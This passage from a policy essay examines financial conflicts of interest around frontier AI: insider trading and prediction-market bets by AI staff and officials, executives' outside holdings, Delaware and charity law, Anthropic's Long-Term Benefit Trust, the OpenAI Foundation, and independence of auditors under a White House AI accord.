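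The closest case is probably that of Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. He bought options in a similar company, Incyte, just after learning that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. A jury found him liable in a civil case in 2024. His employer's policy expressly forbade using its information to trade in other companies' securities, which made the breach easier to show. One trial verdict doesn't settle the question for other courts, and an employee of an AI company could argue that investors already expected the release or that its effect on the other company was unpredictable.

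The misappropriation theory of insider trading protects the owner of the information, so it does not stop the owner from trading on it. An AI developer that bet against software companies before releasing its own model would breach no duty to the source of the information, because the developer is the source. An employee who traded with the developer's permission might also avoid liability under this theory.

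### Bets on prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. These markets have grown quickly. Customers of Kalshi, one of the two largest, bet more than $260 billion from January to early October 2026, triple the total for all of 2025, according to KJZZ's *Kalshi taps former FBI agent to fight against money laundering* (2026).

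Inside information is usually worth far more here than in the stock market. If the engineer put $10,000 into shares that rose by 5% on the news, she would gain $500. If she instead bet the money on the release date, buying 50,000 contracts at 20 cents each, she would gain $40,000. In practice, her own buying would push up the price and limit her gain.

Bets on Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia in November 2026 show how large the profits can be. The Daily Beast's *‘Suspicious’ Polymarket Accounts Cash In on Sex-Mad CEO’s Return* describes 16 accounts on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, that together made more than $340,000. One account spent nearly $2,700, partly on contracts priced at 3 cents, and made more than $49,000. Nobody has publicly identified the bettors, and the pattern doesn't prove that they had inside information. People in government as well as at Nvidia might have known in advance,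 because the White House had been lobbying the board.

OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for using confidential company information to bet on prediction markets. The company did not disclose the employee's name or the sums involved, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The data firm Unusual Whales had found 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events across 60 Polymarket accounts. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. Without details of the employee's trades, outsiders can't tell whether any of these accounts belonged to the employee.

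In May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million, using information from an internal tool that carried a "Google Confidential" banner. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reported that one of his alleged bets was that the singer d4vd would be the most-searched person of the year. The information was about searches rather than AI, but prosecutors could use the same theory against an engineer who used inside information to bet on a model's release. Google said it was working with law enforcement.

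Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the case, arguing that he was only gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). They also argued that US law doesn't apply to a foreigner trading from Zurich (TecnoAndroid, *Polymarket, la difesa dell’ingegnere Google*). The government replied that Google is a US company, and said it would show that some of the people on the other side of his bets were in the United States.

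### Where the law is unsettled

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets, has a fraud rule that copies the wording of the securities rule. An event contract has no shareholders, so only the misappropriation theory can apply. In February 2026 the agency warned that trading in breach of a duty to an employer could be fraud (Gibson Dunn, *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users*, 2026). In a speech, its enforcement director, David Miller, called it a "myth" that insider-trading law doesn't apply to prediction markets (Munis, Fortune, 2026).

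The commodities charges depend heavily on whether a bet is a "swap", which here means a contract on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. In November a federal judge in New York ruled that one platform's sports contracts were not swaps, according to The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026). By the same reasoning, a contract on the most-searched singer might not be a swap either. A contract on the release of a frontier model seems more likely to qualify, because a software company could buy one to insure against lost sales. On 4 December the CFTC finalised a rule asserting its authority to allow some disputed contracts (Keely, 2026, *CFTC Rule Adds New Twist To Prediction Markets' Legal Brawl*), but judges will still decide what the statute means.

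Wire fraud doesn't require an exchange, but the defendant must have taken property. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that a company's confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company. A secret release date probably has such value, since a rival could use it to launch first. Government information is harder to classify. The same court held in 2022 that advance information about Medicare payment rates was regulatory and so not property. An official who bet on a forthcoming chip-export rule might have the same defence to a wire fraud charge.

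That official would still face two provisions of commodities law. One bars federal employees and agents from trading on nonpublic information they get through their posts. The other bars anyone from misappropriating federal information and trading on it. Neither requires the information to be property, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). Lawyers call these provisions the "Eddie Murphy rule", after the 1983 film *Trading Places*, in which Murphy's character profits from a stolen crop report.

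### Soldiers and secret operations

The first prosecution under the Eddie Murphy rule is the best guide to how courts might treat an official who bets on AI policy, although the case concerns a military secret. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's special forces, helped plan the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market* alleges that he bet about $33,000 on Polymarket and made about $410,000. He placed most of the bets the night before the capture, according to the CFTC complaint described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. soldier charged with using classified intel to win $400K Polymarket bet* (2026).

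Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. On 26 October Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the charges. She held that the misappropriation theory applies to commodities law and that military plans can be property, because much of their value to the government comes from their secrecy. She left for trial the question of whether the event contracts were swaps. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) describes the government's argument that investors in Venezuelan debt could have used these contracts to protect themselves.

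Section 208, the criminal statute on financial conflicts, doesn't cover Van Dyke because he is an enlisted soldier. The Eddie Murphy rule can still apply to him. It could also apply to AI company staff who work on military contracts, because one part of it covers "any person". Those companies could also be liable if they ignored warning signs.

In August, NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026) relayed a report that US authorities were preparing to charge another serviceman, who allegedly made more than $1 million betting on operations against Iran and Venezuela.

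In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors indicted an air force reserve major and a civilian friend under security and bribery laws. The major allegedly learned the date of Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran in a classified briefing and sent it to the friend, who won $162,663 on Polymarket and split the money (Ynet's *An Air Force major knew about the date of the attack*). Both are charged with passing classified information, bribery and obstruction of justice, and the friend is also charged with aggravated espionage. The military said it had found no operational damage (The Straits Times' *Israel indicts reservist, civilian over betting on military operations*). In August, another air force major was expected to be charged with breach of trust over similar bets, pending a hearing (The Yeshiva World's *BETTING SCANDAL*).

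A bet can also reveal the inside information behind it. Judge Garnett cited reports that foreign adversaries study prediction markets for signs of US operations. Similarly, a rival or a hostile government that saw a sudden run of bets on a new model missing its release date could infer that something had gone wrong in testing.

### What policies and ethics rules forbid

OpenAI's policy forbids employees from using nonpublic information in outside financial markets. Some employers' policies are narrower. Nick Roos, who heads a team of financial-fraud prosecutors in New York, has warned that a ban on buying company stock may not clearly cover event contracts, which are bets on the outcomes of events. Employers can often monitor brokerage accounts but may not be able to see these bets.

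An AI company's policy should therefore name prediction markets and cover bets on its products, staff and announcements, as well as trades in the shares of companies that a release might affect. It could also require employees to declare their prediction-market accounts. Polymarket's transactions are public but under pseudonyms, so a company that knew which accounts belonged to its staff could check their bets itself.

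Prediction-market platforms have their own rules, which can be broader than federal law (Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct*, 2026). Kalshi gave an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast a two-year suspension, took back $5,397.58 in profits, and imposed a $15,000 penalty (JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*). Ignoring the suspension, bets with that profit and penalty would make money on average if the chance of detection was below about 26%.

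The White House warned its staff in 2026 not to use private information on prediction markets, according to Golden of the Associated Press. In August Gabriel Perez, President Trump's former teleprompter operator, settled with the CFTC over bets on the words the president would say. Van Dyke's case also brought calls from both parties for tighter regulation. Trump's administration would write any new rules, and his eldest son advises Kalshi and Polymarket and has invested in Polymarket, according to CBS News' *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to charges of gambling on Maduro raid* (2026).

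These rules mostly target the use of secret information, but some bettors can also influence the outcome. An official who had bet that a model would not be released by June would have a financial reason to find fault with it before then. For AI testers, a flat ban on such bets, like the Federal Reserve's, would be easier to enforce than a ban on misusing information.

### Asking the model for advice

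No one in the cases above was accused of using an AI system to choose a trade. This is only weakly reassuring, because such use would be very hard to notice without good records.

Three standards of conduct apply to federal officials (5 CFR 2635.702 to 704). Officials may not use public office for their own private gain or that of friends or relatives. They may not use nonpublic information in a financial transaction or to further anyone's private interests. They may use government property, including data-processing capabilities and services bought with public money, only for authorised purposes. Officials can lose their jobs for breaking these rules, but the rules are not in themselves criminal laws.

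An official who tests an unreleased AI model for security flaws might ask it which shares to buy with her $300,000 in savings. If its advice raised her annual return by ten percentage points, she would gain an extra $30,000 in a year, three times the expected cost in the earlier model of temptation.

An agency employee who asks a restricted model for personal advice has probably broken the property rule, even if the advice is bad and she ignores it. In a close parallel from the regulation, a CFTC employee may not use an office subscription to an investors' information service for personal investment research. Because agencies can allow some personal use of office equipment, they should say plainly that restricted models are excluded.

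If she also pasted in a draft export rule and traded on the answer, she would break the rule on nonpublic information and might commit insider trading. Advice based entirely on public facts is a harder case. Investors may normally profit from better analysis, but hers is better only because her job gave her the model. The answer itself is arguably nonpublic information, since she got it through her job and the public can't get it. The property rule is more useful for AI because it doesn't depend on that argument.

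To detect this, an investigator would need several records:

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| A personal login and the time of each session | Who asked, and whether a trade followed |
| Full questions, answers and uploaded files | Whether the question was private or contained government secrets |
| The official task for each session | Whether the question fitted the person's duties |
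| Dated trades and declared betting accounts | Whether the person acted on the answer |

The agency would have to keep the logs for longer than it takes for trades to be reported. Senior officials can report a share purchase up to 45 days after making it, so an agency that deleted its logs after 30 days would often have no logs to compare with the trade. The reviewer would need clearance to read the logs and should also be barred from trading on them.

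Matching questions to trades works best for people whose jobs have little to do with companies. Suppose an official asks about chipmakers for work on 100 of the year's 250 working days and buys a chipmaker's shares on a random working day. There is a 40% chance that she asked about chipmakers that day. For a colleague who asks once a year, the chance is 0.4%. An official who works on AI policy could also disguise a private question as a work question, such as which suppliers a new rule would help.

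She could also leave the trading to someone else. According to the Israeli indictment, the major supplied the date and the friend placed the bet, so a check of the major's own trades would not have found the bet.

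## Executives' stakes in and around AI companies

The chief executive of an AI company can own shares in the company, its suppliers and its customers. The ethics rules for public officials don't apply to company executives, and investors usually want executives to own a large part of the business they run. Company law mostly allows these holdings but regulates the company's deals with its leaders or their other businesses.

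### How company law treats self-dealing

Many large US companies, including OpenAI's for-profit business, are Delaware corporations. Their directors and officers owe a duty of loyalty, which means putting the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Related-party transactions make that duty harder to keep. For example, if a chief executive owns part of a power company that sells electricity to his AI company, a high price costs the AI company money and makes him richer.

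When shareholders challenge such a deal, a Delaware court may require the people who benefited to prove that both the price and the process were fair. Section 144 of Delaware's company law gives them ways to avoid that test. Under the 2025 amendments, a deal involving an interested director or officer is safe if:

- a majority of the disinterested directors, knowing the material facts, approve it in good faith and without gross negligence
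- a majority of the votes cast by informed, uncoerced and disinterested shareholders are in favour
- or it is fair to the company and its shareholders.

If most of the board has an interest in the deal, a committee of at least two disinterested directors has to approve it. Meeting these conditions used to mainly stop a court from cancelling a deal because of the conflict, but according to Open Casebook, it now also blocks damages and other court orders against the people involved. Cooley (2026) explains that many people saw the change as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of leaving Delaware. The state's Supreme Court upheld the change in February 2026, including for most earlier deals. JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* notes that shareholders can still claim a breach of duty but have less chance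 of a remedy.

Approval by disinterested directors works much like a waiver for an official. But an agency that waives section 208 must consider how substantial the official's interest is, while section 144 sets no limit on what an executive may gain. The protection also depends on what the directors know, and often only the executive can tell them.

### Charity law and public listings

OpenAI's leaders are also subject to charity law, because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and claims a 26% stake in it, according to Fortune (2026). A US charity may buy from its insiders at a fair price, but it may not enrich them. If a public charity overpays an insider, federal law taxes the excess at 25%, and at a further 200% if the insider doesn't return it. State attorneys general can also sue. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's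 case are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025).

These rules protect the Foundation's own assets. If the company overpaid a supplier by $100 million, the Foundation would indirectly bear about $26 million of the loss. An attorney general would probably have a harder case than if the Foundation had made the payment itself.

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, while the company is private, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of it can sue to enforce that balance. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so 2% would have been worth about $17 billion. If the company listed on a stock market, shareholders who together owned $2 million of shares could sue.

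A stock market listing would also reveal more about executives' interests. US securities rules require a listed company to describe deals above $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has a material interest, and to explain how it reviews them. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted a draft of its listing document to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 8 June 2026. The submission was confidential, so the public can't read it until the company decides to go ahead.

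### Sam Altman's outside holdings

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's investments comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. In May 2026 Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The largest was about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a nuclear fusion power plant. Altman also had $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

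Altman owns roughly a third of Helion and chaired its board until March 2026. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for the deal. The two companies signed an agreement on future electricity supplies in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides". According to GeekWire, he explained that the recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

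That recusal is narrower than the one section 208 requires of officials, for whom recommending a deal counts as taking part in it. An official with the same stake would have needed a waiver before vouching for Helion. Delaware law puts more weight on who approves the deal, so an executive can propose it if informed, disinterested directors make the decision. The difference matters because a board can choose only among the deals it hears about, and Altman said "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on securing energy and computing power.

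The sums at stake may have grown since then. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Private investors had valued Helion at $5.4 billion. At the higher valuation, Altman's stake would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper. Helion told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal and had left its board so that the two companies could explore working together.

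In another case, Altman himself helped negotiate OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit, agreed in 2024. At the time, he held a stake in Reddit that had been worth more than $600 million on the company's first day of trading that year. He said the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the dispute behind the deal. Other people were in the room, and the board was to approve the final terms. He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". He had sold the stake by the end of 2025.

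An executive can have little to gain personally from a large deal. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the chipmaker Cerebras, but Altman's Cerebras stake was worth only $3.2 million. Even if the deal had doubled Cerebras's value, his gain would have been about 0.2% of the value of his Helion stake.

### Greg Brockman's stake

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Associated Press, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). A 1% rise in OpenAI's value would add about $300 million to the value of his stake.

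Brockman has also invested in companies that Altman backs. According to *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman*, he owns part of Helion, and he owned Cerebras shares while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the chipmaker. Altman had also given him a percentage of the family office that manages Altman's personal wealth. An adviser to Musk warned in an email that this might give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". When this came up in court, Brockman stopped short of calling himself loyal to Altman.

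These ties make it harder to find someone to take over when Altman steps aside from a deal. Brockman also owns part of Helion, so if he handled a Helion deal in Altman's place, there would still be a conflict of interest. The testimony doesn't show that this happened, but a board needs to know about such ties before it decides who should negotiate.

### The inquiries and the lawsuit

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. According to press reports quoted by the House Oversight Committee, one reason for the firing was that the directors knew little about his personal investments. A new board then set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts among directors and officers. OpenAI never disclosed the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*.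 Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the directors who approved later deals knew all the material facts.

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the House committee's Republican chair, asked OpenAI for a briefing and for the audit committee's documents by 22 May. The House committee does not appear to have published any findings since.

Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's listing documents. Their letter accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" (West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*). They also argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers", because funds that track the market would have to include such a large company (Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026)). The SEC declined to comment.

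Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, Hindustan Times reported. Taylor was well placed to know what Altman had told the board, but he also had a reason to defend the board's supervision of Altman. Publishing the audit committee's findings would therefore be more persuasive than his testimony.

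Altman's critics have interests too. Musk competes with OpenAI, and Comer had supported Musk's government cost-cutting work. But the figures for Altman's holdings came out in court, and he confirmed the most important ones under oath. The dispute is mostly about how he used his influence.

Musk's lawsuit did not settle that dispute. He had accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business, and his complaint alleged self-dealing over Helion. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found in less than two hours that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found the claims late, so they never considered whether anyone had breached a charitable trust.

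Musk said he would appeal. The case still includes competition claims, and Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that the judge appointed a mediator in July and had not yet issued the separate judgment Musk wanted so he could appeal immediately. His companies' other suit against OpenAI, due for trial in Texas in March 2027, concerns competition between chatbots, not Altman's investments (Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026)).

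### Would a stake in OpenAI help?

Altman has no direct shares in OpenAI, but he confirmed that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had therefore misled the Senate in 2023 by saying he had no equity, and Altman's lawyers accused Musk's lawyer of making "unsubstantiated allegations" (Tech Brew).

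The attorneys general treated Altman's lack of direct equity as a weakness, writing that it left "only limited alignment" between his finances and OpenAI's. This is the usual argument that leaders take better care of a company when they share in its losses.

A simple calculation supports the diagnosis but not the remedy. Suppose OpenAI overpays a supplier by an amount x. If an executive owns a fraction a of OpenAI and a fraction b of the supplier, then the executive's net gain is

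x × (b − a)

An executive who owned a third of the supplier and no OpenAI shares would gain about $33 million if OpenAI overpaid the supplier by $100 million. Owning 5% of OpenAI as well would reduce that gain by only 15%, to about $28 million. That 5% would be worth about $43 billion at the March valuation, so it would be a very expensive way to reduce the temptation. The executive could remove the temptation entirely by selling the supplier shares.

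The opposite view is that equity pushes leaders to release models too early. Altman made a similar argument about outside investors in autumn 2026. He said OpenAI would not go public until it could make confident safety claims about its models, because it might otherwise feel pressure to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private While Anthropic Eyes IPO*. An executive with $30 billion of shares could feel that pressure even at a private company.

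Suppose an early release would raise OpenAI's value by 1% but carries a small chance of an accident that makes the shares worthless. A shareholder gains on average if that chance is below about 1%. The threshold is the same for an employee with $3,000 of shares and for Brockman with $30 billion, because both the gain and the loss grow with the stake. Equity therefore gives leaders a reason to fear an accident that would ruin the company. But this calculation excludes the harm to everyone else, so a shareholder could accept a 0.9% chance of a disaster that the public would never accept. The size of the stake still matters, because a possible gain of $300 million is more likely than one of $30 to outweigh a person's doubts.

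OpenAI's record doesn't clearly favour either side. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, said on leaving in 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to products, which suggests that lacking equity isn't enough to make a chief executive cautious. Delaying the listing fits the cautious picture better, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Its leaders had reportedly decided by June against a 2026 listing, after watching SpaceX's shares rise and then fall below their offer price (Сега, *Ръководителят на OpenAI не отрече, че ИИ може да унищожи човечеството*), and the company could still raise money privately. Waiting also puts off the disclosure of related-party deals, which is a drawback for anyone worried about conflicts of interest.

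Broader evidence comes from a 2011 study of banks by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, which compared how each bank fared in the financial crisis with how much its chief executive had stood to gain or lose from the share price beforehand. Banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better, and by some measures did worse. Most of the chief executives had not sold their shares in time, so they lost heavily along with other shareholders. They seem to have misjudged the risks, and holding more equity would not have prevented that.

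Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann pointed out that the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion, before both banks collapsed. An AI company could guard against early cashing out by requiring leaders to hold their shares for several years after each major release. It could also cancel part of their award after a serious incident, even if the share price had recovered, so that they have a reason to avoid harming outsiders.

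### Limits on gain

Another approach is to limit how much anyone can make from AI. The limits that companies and researchers have tried or proposed differ greatly in who could enforce them:

| Limit | Legal form | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap on returns, 2019 to 2025 | Agreements with investors | The nonprofit, whose board could also agree to change them |
| The OpenAI Foundation's commitments since 2025 | Conditions of official approval for the restructuring | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
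| Windfall Clause | A contract, if a company signs one | Whoever the contract names, such as a charitable trust |
| Founders' giving pledges | Usually a public promise | Usually nobody, though a named charity that has relied on a pledge can sometimes sue |

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. A $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap would have done little to discourage a hasty release in the early years, because an investor whose stake had grown only tenfold would still gain from any further rise.

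OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns in its October 2025 restructuring and gave investors ordinary shares. Whether this leaves the nonprofit worse off depends on how valuable the company becomes. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have received nothing until investors had taken that much, and everything afterwards. With 26% of the company, it does better as long as the total is below about $1.35 trillion ($1 trillion ÷ 0.74). But if the total reached $10 trillion, it would get $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The old cap was therefore worth most to the public if AI made a few people extraordinarily rich, which is the case it was designed for. This calculation ignores dilution by new investors and a warrant that could give the nonprofit more shares.

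In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large future profits. If the threshold were 1% of world output, the promise would start to apply at annual profits of roughly $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned. A company that thinks it is unlikely to earn that much gives up little by signing now, but would have a strong reason to refuse if such profits became likely.

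That timing is also the proposal's main weakness. A company with trillion-dollar profits could afford to fight the contract for years, move its profits to a business that never signed it, or lobby for a law that cancelled it. The clause also wouldn't reduce executives' ordinary temptations, since a release that added $10 billion to profits would usually leave them well below the threshold.

**Giving pledges.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder with $10 billion of shares who honours such a pledge would keep $20 million of the $100 million gained from a 1% rise in their value, which is still far more than the gains that led to the rules for officials. Founders can make a pledge binding by transferring the shares to a charitable fund straight away, since they normally can't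 take them back.

A founder who has pledged to give money away and expects it to save lives may want a higher share price as much as one who plans to spend the money, and may feel less guilty about taking risks to raise the price.

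## Overseers who hold no stake

Someone deciding whether to approve a risky release will judge it more fairly if they don't own shares in the company. A company can therefore give outsiders with no stake the power to appoint directors, veto a decision or inspect its safety tests, without changing what its executives own. In the earlier model of temptation, inspection raises the chance of detection (p), while a veto means an executive can't make the biased choice alone.

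Overseers who hold no stake gain nothing from either allowing or stopping a bad decision, and they could lose their post if they fight the chief executive. Whether they stop bad decisions therefore depends largely on what they can find out and on who can overrule or replace them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help the company balance profit against its public mission. The trust's special Class T shares entitled it to elect a growing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). A failsafe let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

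The trust has places for five trustees. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Other appointees include Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which says trustees have no financial stake in the company.

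According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Class T stock gives Anthropic's trustees votes but no right to profits. Small indirect stakes are harder to avoid now that broad funds can buy the company's shares. Donations could matter more, since some of the wealth Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away could go to organisations that trustees run or care about.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company needs before it can sell shares to the public, on 26 October and listed in November. The new share structure strengthened the founders' position:

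| | Early October 2026 | Under the listing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust elects | Four of seven, with one of the four seats vacant | A majority of the board's seats |
| Who elects the others | Common shareholders elect two and preferred shareholders one | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the seven co-founders |
| Who can overrule the trust | Nobody under the company's charter; the trust's own agreement is not public | The founders and employees together, on one reading |

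The first column comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer loops. The vacancy left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat.

Even the trust's board majority described in the listing documents may be less secure than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's summary of a news story, says the trust elects only three of seven directors outright. It nominates a seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. This second-hand account fits The Standard's report that Daniela Amodei, a founder, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on the committee. Stock-exchange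 rules usually require the committee's members to be independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The trust is meant to be a safeguard against the founders, but this exemption has helped Amodei join the committee.

The reading in the table's last row comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close study of the filing. On this reading, people with large stakes in Anthropic can overrule the people who have none. Some power to override is defensible, since trustees can make mistakes and nobody outside the trust elects them. Giving that power to investors with no role in running the company would also have provided a check on the trustees, though investors have an even plainer interest in profit. The trust can at least make an override embarrassing, because a listed company has to disclose changes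 to its charter.

The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or stop a release directly. It would have to replace some of its directors and hope that the new ones acted, which might take weeks, while a release decision takes days. The board's safety and risk committee is closer to such decisions. The trust elected both committee members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. But the published rule against a financial stake covers trustees, not the directors they elect, and US companies often pay directors partly in shares.

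Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its trustees know a great deal about public health, economics and law. To challenge a claim that a model is safe, they would need their own technical advisers or a report from someone who had tested the model.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions, according to Fortune (2026). But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If they approve a release for the company and then review it for the Foundation, they are reviewing their own decision.

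The terms that California and Delaware accepted in 2025 partly addressed this overlap. The safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was to sit on the Foundation's board but attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation. A veto that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the Foundation about $22 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors would not lose that money themselves, so this is an institutional conflict rather than a personal one. Anthropic's trust doesn't have this conflict, because its share carries no right to profits.

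OpenAI's experience shows how hard it can be for overseers without a stake to use their power. The nonprofit board had full legal authority to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but it reinstated him after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Many of them had shares they hoped to sell in a planned deal. Any director who considers firing a chief executive now knows that the staff may be able to reverse the decision.

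Fried, a scholar whose paper on such "guardians" Fortune describes, argues instead that the 2023 board hurt investors and also set back the mission it was protecting, and that today's directors are "not really constrained" any more than their predecessors were. Unlike shareholders, a guardian with no stake loses no money by choosing badly. This is a good argument for giving guardians clear duties and making them explain their decisions, but a weaker one for giving them shares, since the harm they are supposed to prevent falls mostly on people who don't own any.

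### Auditors whom the company hires

Trustees and directors need reliable information but get much of it from the managers they oversee. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) is meant to give boards a second source. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

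On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees will "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported, but it has no legal force.

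The accord doesn't define independence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors or methods for their tests, and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that a company could hire the same firm that designed its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before starting an audit and to accept outside review of the audit's quality. Her examples are sound, though her own firm sells AI audits and might gain from rules that favour established auditors.

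US rules for financial auditors are much stricter. An auditor can't own shares in a listed company it audits, or do most kinds of consulting for that company. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, so that managers don't choose who examines them. The accord has a similar committee, but it reads the reports and doesn't choose who writes them.

Even an auditor who owns no shares has a financial interest in being hired again. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a critical report raised the chance of immediately losing the contract by 30 percentage points, it would cost the auditor $7.5 million in expected revenue (0.3 × $25 million). With only six companies under the accord, a lost client would also be hard to replace. An auditor known for leniency might lose business too, because customers and insurers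 would stop trusting its reports. This risk is smaller if nobody outside the company sees the reports.

Political independence is a separate problem. Many of the groups best able to test frontier models have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump's officials had distrusted these groups for that reason, and that David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A developer could use this distrust to justify choosing an auditor it expects to be friendlier.

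### The Gujarat experiment

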